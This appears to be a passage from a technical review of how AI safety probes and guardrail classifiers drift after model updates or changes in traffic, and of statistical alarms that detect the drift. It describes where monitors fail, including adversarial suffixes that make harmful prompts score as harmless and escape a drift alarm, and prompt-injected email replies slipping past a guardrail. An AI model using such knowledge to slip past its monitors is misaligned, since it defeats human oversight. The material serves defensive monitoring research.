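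The FPR doubled in eight of the nine Phase 1 cases but only two of the nine in Phase 2. This may be because turning a base model into an instruct model is the more disruptive kind of update, or because the prompts were formatted differently. In Phase 1 every model read them as plain text, while in Phase 2 the instruct models read them in their usual chat format. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

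The direction of the change also depends on which positions the probe reads. When the researchers repeated Phase 2 with probes that read only the last position of the prompt, the FPR never doubled, and it at least halved in three cases.

AUROC may not be stable for every probe either. At layers other than the best one, it fell by up to 0.106 in Phase 1. With the last-position probes, it fell by 0.048 in one case, about eight times the largest change in the main results. Duan's probes also read only the final token, which might explain part of the larger drops in Duan's study, although Shire and Kim don't explain the difference between the two studies.

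### The two-moment model

Two numbers account for most of the change in the FPR: the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. Statisticians derive them from the first two "moments" of a distribution, so Shire and Kim call their explanation the two-moment model. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ for those after it. The model moves every old harmless score x to

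μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀.

The moved score reaches the threshold T exactly when the old score was at least

T* = μ₀ + (T − μ₁) × σ₀/σ₁.

The new false-positive rate is therefore the share of the old model's scores on harmless inputs that are at or above T*. Keeping the threshold fixed during the update has the same effect as moving it to T* on the old model.

In the earlier bell-curve example, the monitor's harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its threshold is 2.326. If an update raises the mean to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 1.2, T* is (2.326 − 0.6)/1.2, or 1.44. The false-alarm rate is then 7.5%, the share of a standard bell curve above 1.44.

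| Harmless scores after the update | FPR at 2.326 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1% |
| Mean up by 0.6 | 4.2% |
| Standard deviation up to 1.2 | 2.6% |
| Both | 7.5% |

If the harmful scores move by the same rule, their mean goes from 3 to 4.2 and the TPR from 75% to 94%. The AUROC stays at 0.983 because the rule never changes the order of two scores. The rule combines the uniform rise from the opening example with some stretching. It raises the FPR by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. The same update would raise an FPR of 5% to 19%, a factor of 3.8, compared with 7.5 at the stricter threshold. In the real cases too, fewer thresholds failed at a 5% target, where the FPR doubled in five of the 18 cases and halved in one.

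Shire and Kim wrote down their predictions, then tested the two-moment model on 63 combinations of Phase 2 update and layer. It matched the actual change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of them, and a model that moved only the mean did so in 46. Many of the FPRs had hardly changed, so they were easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model matched 17 and the mean-only model matched 9, so the change in spread matters. The two-moment model can only explain a change after the fact, because it needs the new scores of the same prompts whose FPR it describes.

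The kind of training affects how far the scores move. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the Mistral base model on general instructions and on two sets of safety examples. One safety set turned out to contain some of the test prompts. With the other, the error in the false-positive rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about five and a half times as large as with general instructions. This error peaked after 25 training steps.

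Their interpretation is that safety training moves the activations of harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. If so, safety updates may be the most likely to disrupt a safety probe. The experiment used one model and one training run for each set, so this needs more testing.

### Comparing the checks

The two-moment model leads directly to a reliability check. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and calculates the new mean and standard deviation of their scores. The estimated-rate check then compares two bell-curve tails:

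G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

It raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, G is 7.5. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, but an error in the shape of the tail affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so some of it probably cancels.

Shire and Kim compared this check with four others on 156 combinations of Phase 1 case and layer. They call 103 of these damaged because the FPR had, on average, at least doubled or halved. The other 53 were sound. The AUROC rule applies Duan's two criteria to labelled prompts from before the update. The direct recount finds how many of the stored harmless prompts now reach the threshold. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. Shire and Kim also adapted Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which estimates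 accuracy from confidence, to the threshold.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Sound cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| ATC | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct recount | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly everything. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was too sensitive, because it responds to any change in the scores, even one with little effect at the threshold. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new scores, a test at the usual 5% significance level typically detects a shift in the mean once it reaches about 0.15 standard deviations. For the bell-curve monitor, that shift raises the FPR only from 1% to 1.5%. Doubling the FPR to 2% takes a shift of 0.27 standard deviations.

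Similarity between the two models' activations was also a poor guide to changes in the FPR. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a common similarity measure, which equals 1 for a perfect match, was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the FPR tripled. A probe's score depends on a single direction among thousands, so a small shift along that direction can change the score a lot while the activations as a whole stay much the same.

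The estimated-rate check and the direct recount performed about equally well. The recount needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it depends on the few prompts that trigger false alarms. If the true FPR has risen to exactly 2%, the count among 1,000 prompts averages 20 and typically varies by 4 or 5, so it falls short of 20 about half the time. The estimated-rate check is steadier because it uses all 1,000 scores, but it assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

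The averages also obscure differences between updates. For the Qwen2.5 update, the estimated-rate check flagged only about one in three damaged layers, and for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 it wrongly flagged two of the three undamaged layers. The comparison excludes Phase 2, which contains the main case in which the FPR fell by more than half.

In Phase 1, about two-thirds of the combinations were damaged. If only one update in ten caused damage, about half of the estimated-rate check's alarms would be false. That may be acceptable, because responding to an alarm takes little work.

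### Resetting the threshold

The operator already has the new scores of the stored harmless prompts, and can choose a new threshold that flags at most 1% of them without changing the probe or its layer. When Shire and Kim did this in the nine Phase 1 cases, the average FPR returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. The FPR after any one reset varies more, typically by about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 stored prompts and about 0.14 with 5,000. Radar receivers with a constant false-alarm rate adjust their thresholds in a similar way, but continuously and from cells that might contain targets.

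Resetting the threshold corrects only the FPR. In the Mistral case on Aegis 2.0, the TPR was 39.6% before the update and 79.1% after it with the old threshold. The reset lowered it to 35.1%, which is below its original level because the probe separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly less well on the new model. For the same update, the TPR on WildGuardMix went from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other Phase 1 cases, it ended close to or above its original level. Operators who have kept labelled harmful prompts can also run them through the new model to measure the TPR directly.

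The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless prompts that users send. Shire and Kim report that another research group found that a reset restored the FPR only when its prompts came from the same population as the original calibration set. Even when the prompts match well on average, the probe can do worse on particular kinds of prompt. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR rose by a factor of only 1.2 on ordinary harmless prompts, but by a factor of 2.2 on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest.

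An operator without stored prompts might use live traffic to choose a new threshold, setting it so that the monitor flags the same share of requests as before. This works if the share of harmful requests stays the same. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful before the update, and the monitor flags 1% of harmless requests and 40% of harmful ones, or about 1.4% of all traffic. If the harmful share then rises to 5%, harmful requests fill most of the top 1.4% of scores and push the threshold up. In a test of this kind on Aegis 2.0, the true positive rate fell to between 21% and 23%, about half its level before the update.

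Duan's remedy adjusts the activations instead of the threshold. It uses unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, so that the old probe can be used on them. In Duan's tests, this repaired all 111 stale probes to which it applied, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose back above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting such a map on 27 cases, the 18 public ones and nine of their own fine-tunes. One left the FPR wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and the other did so in 13. An operator who repairs the activations therefore still has to check the threshold.

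### Scores that are nearly all 0 or 1

Resetting the threshold requires a range of scores near it. Some guardrails, particularly those that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, produce almost no scores there. The score is usually the probability that the model assigns to the word "harmful" at the end of its output, and after the model has written a paragraph arguing for one answer, that probability is close to 0 or 1.

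*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested one reasoning guardrail with 3 billion parameters that checks both text and images. Of its scores, 99.8% were 0 or 1. Limiting its false-positive rate to 1% reduced its true-positive rate to about a tenth of its previous value.

To see why the loss is so large, suppose 30 of 1,000 stored harmless prompts score exactly 1, the maximum. A threshold of 1 flags all 30, for an FPR of 3%, and any higher threshold flags nothing, including harmful prompts, so no threshold gives an FPR of 1%. The operator could flag a random third of the inputs that score 1, but that would also miss two-thirds of the harmful ones.

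Na's own guardrail, ResponseGuard, reads its score from the model's activations in a single pass, without writing reasoning. Its probabilities take intermediate values, which leaves room to adjust the threshold, and differ from the actual share of harmful cases by 4.3 percentage points on average. The threshold needs adjusting because at 0.5, ResponseGuard interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers when it checked them sentence by sentence. Na tested only one reasoning guardrail, so others may have more usable scores.

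### Other models and new tasks

A threshold transfers even less well between monitors trained separately on different models. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compared six models as the "gate" of an assistant that listens to a conversation and whispers short hints to the user. The gate decides at each pause whether a hint would help, so a false alarm is an unwanted interruption, not a blocked request. The paper tested all six models on the same 28,058 pauses.

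| Gate model | Threshold for 2% FPR | Threshold for 10% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.725 | 0.370 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.710 | 0.350 | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.680 | 0.360 | 74% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 0.445 | 77% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.355 | 0.100 | 66% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.205 | 0.060 | 55% |

A developer who replaced Gemma-3-1B with Llama-3.2-1B and kept the threshold of 0.355 would raise the false-positive rate (FPR) from 2% to slightly over 10%, even though Llama is the better gate. The opposite change would cut the FPR to below 1%, but the gate would miss more of the pauses that need a hint. In the worst combination, Gemma-3-270M's F1-score fell 28 points when it used another model's threshold.

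Thresholds can also fail when the monitor stays the same but its users make new kinds of requests. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a guardrail called DonkeyRail, which compares an email assistant's reply with earlier emails the assistant has read. A close match can mean the assistant is passing on a malicious instruction hidden in one of those emails, but a reply also matches closely when the user asks the assistant to quote an email or reuse a template.

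Xiao set the threshold on 192 legitimate replies so that the probe would flag at most three (under 2%), and it flagged none. Xiao then tested the probe on other legitimate replies, to requests with new wording and source emails in a new format. It flagged 15 of 192 (8%) written by GPT-6 Luna and 69 of 192 (36%) written by GPT-6.1 Sol. At this stricter threshold, the probe also caught only 1 of the 19 Luna replies that did pass on an instruction, compared with 11 at the default threshold of 0.5.

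Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score, so up to three replies could have exceeded it. None did, which means the four highest scores were tied. This was a warning sign, because a tie at the top gives little indication of how high the next reply might score. In an earlier experiment, where the calibration and test requests shared the same templates, the threshold produced no false alarms on the test replies but missed all 13 replies that passed on an instruction. Xiao changed the wording of the requests and the format of the emails together, so the results do not show which change raised the FPR.

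## Alarms that watch a stream of safety-classifier scores

An operator who updates a model knows the date of the update and can run old prompts through the new version, as the estimated-rate check does. When users change what they send, the operator isn't told when, and new prompts have no earlier scores to compare against. An alarm can instead watch the stream of scores for changes. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Jun Wen Leong tested such an alarm on the DeBERTa-based classifier, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

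### A sliding window and a frozen reference

The alarm uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which Shire and Kim also tried on updated probes. With F(x) as the share of a set of scores at or below x, the statistic is

D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|.

The alarm works as follows:

1. Store the first 100 scores as the reference and never change them.
2. Keep the latest 100 scores in a window.
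3. After each new input, replace the oldest score in the window and recalculate D.
4. Raise an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

To choose the threshold, Leong ran this procedure on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of these maxima. Leong also tested windows of 200.

The threshold largely determines how soon the alarm can sound. It was 0.292 in one DeBERTa set-up with windows of 100. DeBERTa scores most harmless prompts near 0, so if every new prompt scored near 1, D would be about k/100 after k new prompts. Even in this extreme case, the alarm would need about 30 new prompts. A single comparison at the 1% level would need a D of only 0.23, but the threshold is higher because the alarm repeats the comparison after every input.

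### 800 simulated streams

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five collections:

- Paraphrases: harmful prompts that GPT-4o had reworded.
- Singlish: harmful prompts in the colloquial English of Singapore.
- Long context: harmful passages inside long harmless text.
- Jailbreaks: real prompts that people wrote to get around a model's safety rules.
- Suffixes: harmful prompts followed by characters that an automatic search had chosen to lower DeBERTa's score.

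With four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions, this gave 800 streams. The alarm eventually sounded in all of them. Leong counted a detection only if the first alarm came after the change and no alarm sounded on a matching stream of harmless prompts. The alarm succeeded in 694 streams, or 86.8%. In the other 106, it sounded before the change, on the matching harmless stream, or both, so every failure was a false alarm.

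The alarm sounded an average of 39.7 inputs after the change with windows of 100, and 45.6 inputs after it with windows of 200. The table gives the average delay, in inputs, over both window sizes.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long context | Jailbreaks | Suffixes | False alarms on harmless streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 2.0% |
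| Llama Guard | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 | 8.0% |

The shortest delays are close to the minimum that the threshold allows. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma took two to three times as long as the other two classifiers on paraphrases and Singlish, so a delay measured on one classifier does not reliably predict the delay on another. Leong suspected that detection is slower when scores on harmless inputs are widely spread. The correlation between spread and delay was 0.97 across the four classifiers but only 0.21 across six versions of DeBERTa, and Leong dropped the idea.

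A chatbot that gets 100,000 requests a day receives 40 inputs in about 35 seconds. A car camera that gives ten readings a second would take four seconds to produce 40, which is more than half the time an attentive driver needs to stop from 65 miles per hour.

The measured false-alarm rates are probably too low, because one of the 50 streams used to set the threshold contained the same 500 prompts as the harmless test streams.

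### Changed scores and lost accuracy

Leong stresses that the 86.8% measures how well the alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The reference consisted of harmless prompts, and most of the prompts that followed were harmful. A perfect classifier would score the first group near 0 and most of the second near 1, so it would set off the alarm sooner than a poor one.

Leong also tested the opposite case, using 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had succeeded in fooling DeBERTa. DeBERTa gave most of them scores near 0, like those of harmless prompts, and its alarm failed in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard still recognised most of the 22 as harmful, and its alarm detected them in 14 of 40 runs. With only 22 new prompts, D can rise by at most about 0.22 in a window of 100, so the test was hard for any classifier. But DeBERTa's alarm also failed because a classifier that mistakes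 harmful prompts for harmless ones gives them normal-looking scores.

Two of the collections also contain prompts that don't match their labels. The test program cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long-context prompts, so the alarm was reacting to the remaining harmless text in those prompts. In a sample of the paraphrases, 14% to 20% were refusals that GPT-4o wrote instead of rewording the prompt. When Leong removed the refusals that a filter could identify and repeated part of the test, the delays changed little.

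### False alarms on mixed traffic

The harmless prompts in the main test all came from one research collection, but a real service receives many kinds. Leong therefore added chat-assistant conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, for a total of 3,768 harmless prompts, and ran DeBERTa's alarm with its old threshold. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Harmless code and fiction get slightly different scores from harmless ordinary questions, and the KS statistic responds to any difference.

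When Leong recalculated the threshold on the mixed prompts, the rate fell to 2.6%. An operator would have to calibrate on a sample of the service's own traffic and recalibrate when the mix changes. The mixture came from public datasets, so a live service's traffic could be easier or harder. Leong had also removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. On unfiltered traffic, the classifier itself would produce many false alarms, regardless of the drift alarm.

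### Why the automatic correction failed

An alarm is more useful if the system can then correct itself. Leong tried this with prediction sets. For each prompt, the system uses the score to list the plausible labels ("harmless", "harmful", both or neither), and it abstains unless the list has exactly one. The system aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the true label for 90% of prompts. Before the shift, coverage was 88% to 92% across the four classifiers. On the paraphrases, it fell to 39.5% for DeBERTa and 17.5% for Llama Guard.

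The correction used importance weighting, which gives old labelled prompts more influence if they resemble the new ones. Leong trained a small linear classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones using the safety classifier's internal representations. Each old prompt's weight was the linear classifier's odds that the prompt was new, limited to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four safety classifiers, the small classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It classified every old prompt as old with certainty, so every weight fell to the lower limit of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they made little difference, and Llama Guard's coverage on paraphrases rose by only 1.5 points. The program gave no error message when this happened. For DeBERTa, the fourth safety classifier, the weights varied and coverage on paraphrases recovered to 78.5%.

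The separation was perfect partly because the representations are large. Llama Guard describes each prompt with 4,096 numbers, and the small classifier was trained on only 500 prompts. A linear rule with more parameters than examples can separate almost any two groups, even two random halves of the same data. Leong checked this on Text-Moderation by splitting old prompts at random. The small classifier sorted 94% of its training prompts correctly, but its AUROC on unseen prompts was 0.53, close to chance.

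Compressing the representations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised coverage on the jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong measured the gain only for this shift. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again.

Importance weighting also assumes that the old data contain the same kinds of examples as the new data, only in different proportions. In this test every old labelled prompt was harmless and every new one counted as harmful, so there were no old harmful prompts to give more weight to. The recovered coverage is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on real traffic.

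### The cost of checking again and again

The more often an alarm runs its test, the more likely it is to give a false alarm at some point, as with a guardrail on a long prompt. With a 1% test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, over 100 independent windows and more than 99% over 500. Leong's windows overlap, which lowers the figure, and Leong sets the threshold from the maximum over a whole stream, which accounts for the repeated tests. But those streams had at most 500 inputs, and the chatbot receives 200 stretches of 500 requests a day. An operator who restarted the alarm for each stretch would get about six false alarms a day at the intended rate of 3% per stretch, and between 4 and 19 at the rates in the table.

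Sequential tests let an operator look at the data after every input without inflating the chance of a false alarm. One kind works like gambling. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each input, that its score will differ from the old average. Wealth is updated by

W_t = W_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t (s_t − μ₀)),

where s_t is the new score, μ₀ the old average and λ_t the size and direction of the bet. If nothing has changed, the score is on average equal to μ₀, so the game is fair and wealth does not grow on average. If the scores have moved and the gambler bets in the right direction, wealth multiplies. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a 1% limit.

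By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. Take α = 0.01, and suppose every gambler stops on reaching 100. A fair game cannot raise the gamblers' average wealth above 1, but if more than 1% of them reached 100, their wealth alone would bring the average above 1. The limit therefore holds for the whole life of the monitor, however often the operator checks it.

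### How long a betting test takes

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rises by δ. The best bet multiplies wealth by exp(δx − δ²/2), where x is the distance of the new score from the old mean. After the rise, x averages δ, so the logarithm of wealth grows by δ²/2 per input. It has to reach ln(1/α), which takes about

2 ln(1/α) / δ² inputs.

| Rise in the mean, in standard deviations | Inputs at a 1% limit | Inputs at a 0.1% limit |
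|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 147 | 221 |
| 0.1 | 921 | 1,382 |

Halving the shift quadruples the delay, while a tenfold stricter limit on false alarms lengthens it by only half.

These figures assume that the gambler starts just as the scores change and knows the size of the change. If the gambler starts earlier, the same bets lose money on average until the change. With δ at 0.5, the logarithm of wealth falls by an average of 0.125 per input, so after 1,000 unchanged inputs the gambler needs roughly another 1,000 to win back the losses, and then the 37. A gambler who adapts the bets loses less but still has losses to win back.

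Leong's scan test avoids this by starting a new gambler at every input and retiring each after 50 inputs. Because 50 gamblers play at once, each needs 50 times the wealth to set off the alarm. In the bell-curve example with a 1% limit, the logarithm of a gambler's wealth would have to reach 8.5, but a shift of 0.5 adds only about 6.3 on average in 50 inputs. Because scores vary, about three in ten of the gamblers who play entirely after the change would still reach 8.5. A lasting shift gives many gamblers a chance to do so, so the scan would usually catch it within about 200 inputs, but it could easily miss a brief one. In Leong's tests, one setting of the scan test kept false alarms at or below 1% for all four classifiers. It detected every shift for the two conventional classifiers but only 57% to 77% of shifts for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

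The guarantee also requires knowing the old average exactly. An average estimated from 500 scores is typically off by 0.045 standard deviations, which affects the test in the same way as a small shift. By the formula above, a gambler who found the right bet would raise an alarm on normal traffic after about 4,600 inputs, or roughly an hour for the chatbot. In Leong's simulations, which stopped after 500 inputs and had a 5% limit on false alarms, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the exact average and 1.0% to 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores.

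The KS alarm can also be quicker than a betting test. On 120 streams with abrupt shifts, where both had the same 500 reference scores, the KS alarm took 27.5 inputs on average and the betting test took 35.7.

### When only part of the traffic changes

New kinds of prompt usually arrive mixed with the old. If they make up 12% of traffic, a window of 100 prompts contains about 12 of them, far too few to reach the alarm threshold of 0.292. In a simulation with artificial scores, the KS alarm detected at least 80% of the shifts only once new prompts made up 20% of traffic.

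A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test is better at detecting such faint, lasting changes because it accumulates evidence across inputs. It subtracts the usual level and an allowance from each score, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. In the same simulation, it detected a 4% share after about 930 inputs and a 12% share after 88. Its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic is unclear, since two runs of Leong's experiment gave rates of 100% and 6.6%.

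A loss of signal is even harder to detect when harmful requests are rare. In the earlier bell-curve example, 100 of the chatbot's 100,000 daily requests are harmful, and halving the signal lowers the average score of all requests by 0.0015 standard deviations. By the delay formula, a test of the average would need about 4 million inputs, or 41 days, to detect this. A count of very high scores would react faster, because about 19 requests a day score above 4 before the change and about 4 do afterwards. But, as with the count of flagged requests, a fall could also mean that fewer harmful requests were coming in.

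### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An alarm for changed inputs is an imperfect substitute for an alarm for errors, because it can go off when the model is right and miss cases where the model is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) separates inputs that differ from the training data from inputs on which the model is wrong. In its example, a network sorts small photographs into ten classes. Brightening the photographs moderately lowered the network's accuracy by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% correctly, so a check that rejected all the brightened photographs would mostly reject right answers. The network also misclassified some ordinary photographs, which a check for unfamiliar inputs would accept.

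To see whether this matters in practice, they tested six checks on two kinds of network and 27 sets of altered or unfamiliar images. Very good results at spotting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and comparing the checks on those results did not identify the one that caught errors best. They conclude that researchers should score each check by the wrong answers it catches, which is easy in testing because the labels are available.

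### D3M and disagreement between models

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which Viet Nguyen and colleagues propose in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, tries to ignore harmless shifts without using any labels after release. It relies on the idea that where the training data settle the answer, other models that fit those data equally well will give the same answer, and where the data don't settle it, they will differ. The method has three steps:

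1. Train the model so that its last layer produces a range of possible outputs for each input instead of a single one. The model's official answer comes from the average.
2. Take a batch of inputs from normal conditions and draw many alternative sets of answers from that range. For each set, calculate the share of answers that differ from the official ones, and record the highest share. Repeat this for many batches.
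3. In use, calculate the same highest share for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it is above, say, the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

Suppose a hospital uses D3M on a model that predicts deaths, and under normal conditions the highest disagreement stays below 9% in 95 of 100 batches. If the patients get older but disagreement stays at 7%, D3M would not raise an alarm, but a KS test on the patients' ages would. If a new disease appears and disagreement rises to 20%, D3M would raise an alarm.

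Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart-disease records and tissue slides from different hospitals, two versions of a collection of small photographs, and hospital records for predicting death within 14 days. They report few false alarms on harmless shifts and detection rates on harmful ones that are competitive with standard methods. They also prove that, under assumptions about how the data change, D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms on harmless ones. Unlike most earlier disagreement methods, it needs no training data after release, which helps when those data are private medical records.

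The 5% limit applies to each batch, so a hospital that checks one batch a day would get a false alarm about every 20 days. Varying only the last layer is a greater weakness, because the alternative answers mostly agreed with the official ones. To add variety, the method draws each alternative answer at random according to the model's own probabilities. Disagreement therefore depends heavily on the model's confidence, and a model that becomes confidently wrong may produce little disagreement.

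A second, separately trained model shares that weakness to a lesser degree. Leong compared DeBERTa's scores with Llama Guard's on 49 prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attack with optimised suffixes. The two scores differed enough to raise an alarm on 37 prompts, compared with 6 when the suffixes were random and of the same length. The attack targeted only one of the two models, and noise that confuses both at once would cause less disagreement.

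### Adding a few human labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine labels. At each step in its experiments, a person labels one input, and another model labels that input and 15 more. The estimate of the monitored model's error is

machine-label error on the unlabelled inputs + (human-label error − machine-label error) on the labelled inputs.

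If the error rate based on machine labels is 12% on the unlabelled inputs and 11% on the labelled ones, where the rate based on human labels is 16%, the estimate is 12 + (16 − 11) = 17%. This correction makes the estimate right on average, however poor the machine labels are. Poor machine labels only make it noisier, and the method uses past data to set how much weight they get.

The alarm compares the average error since monitoring began with the error in normal conditions. It sounds when a lower bound on the average error exceeds an upper bound on the normal error by more than a chosen tolerance. Like the betting test, the lower bound holds at all times simultaneously. The upper bound accounts for uncertainty in the estimate of the normal error. Together, the bounds limit the chance that the alarm ever sounds without a harmful shift. The experiments used a loose limit of 25%.

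| Test | Error passes the limit | Alarm with human and machine labels | Alarm with human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, gradually increasing noise | step 600 | step 760 | step 800 |
| Language model, harder questions from step 200 | step 280 | step 500 | step 530 |

In the image test, a monitor that used no human labels never raised an alarm. The machine labels shortened the delay between crossing the limit and the alarm by about a fifth in the image test and an eighth in the question-answering test. Better labelling models shortened it more. In the question-answering test, the average alarm came at step 509 with a small open model as the labeller and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

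Both alarms still went off long after the error had become too high, partly because they track the average error since monitoring began. Suppose the normal error is 5%, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the error jumps to 25% after 1,000 good steps. The average passes 10% only after about 333 bad steps. After 10,000 good steps, it would take about 3,333. Allowing for random variation delays the alarm further. An operator could restart the average regularly, but each restart adds another opportunity for a false alarm.

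The method also needs people to label a random sample of inputs, which works badly when harm is rare. For the chatbot, halving the signal raises the share of harmful requests the monitor misses from 25% to 80%. Total errors rise only from about 1,024 to 1,079 per 100,000 requests, because false alarms on harmless requests far outnumber misses. An alarm on the overall error would therefore barely respond. The operator would have to weight misses much more heavily than false alarms, or sample more requests from groups where harm is common and correct for the uneven sampling.

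### When the scores stay the same

A classifier's confidence can fall far more slowly than its accuracy. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, trained a simple text classifier on messages from 11 Telegram channels in January 2026 to predict which messages people would forward most. They then applied it unchanged to later months. Their signal, which required no labels, was one minus the probability the classifier gave its chosen answer, averaged over all messages. If the probabilities were well calibrated, this signal would equal the error rate.

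| Month | Confidence signal | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| February | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| March | 0.247 | 0.275 |
| April | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| May | 0.242 | 0.346 |

From January to May, error rose from 0.134 to 0.346, while the signal rose only from 0.212 to 0.242. The signal was 8 percentage points above the error in January and 10 below it in May. From March to May, the error kept rising while the signal fell slightly. On Reddit posts about climate, error rose from 0.153 to 0.345 between 2019 and 2023, while the signal rose from 0.241 to 0.268.

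Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that the signal anticipates failure, because the signal and the error rank the periods in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. But each correlation uses only five periods, and a rank correlation does not measure the size of the changes. An operator who saw the signal rise by 0.03 could not have known that the error had more than doubled. A combined signal was more useful for sorting individual messages. When the Telegram classifier classified only the 70% of messages with the lowest estimated risk, its error fell from 0.29 to 0.23.

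People's choices about what to forward can change even when the messages read the same, and no label-free check can detect that change. These checks use only the inputs and the model. If the model and the distribution of inputs stay the same, so do the distributions of scores, disagreement rates and confidence, and the alarm sounds no more often than it would by chance. Garg and colleagues' proof that no label-free estimate of accuracy works for every shift uses the same fact.

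A company might decide, for example, that its chatbot should no longer give advice on drug doses. If 3% of requests ask for such advice and the guardrail lets them all through, its error rate rises by 3 percentage points when the rule changes, while the requests and their scores stay the same. If the error had been 2% and people labelled random requests under the new rule, a betting test with a 1% limit would need about 280 labels to detect the rise to 5%. The company knows the date of its decision, though, and could relabel its stored prompts under the new rule before the change takes effect. It would not know the date if the change came from outside, such as when users give an innocent phrase a harmful meaning.
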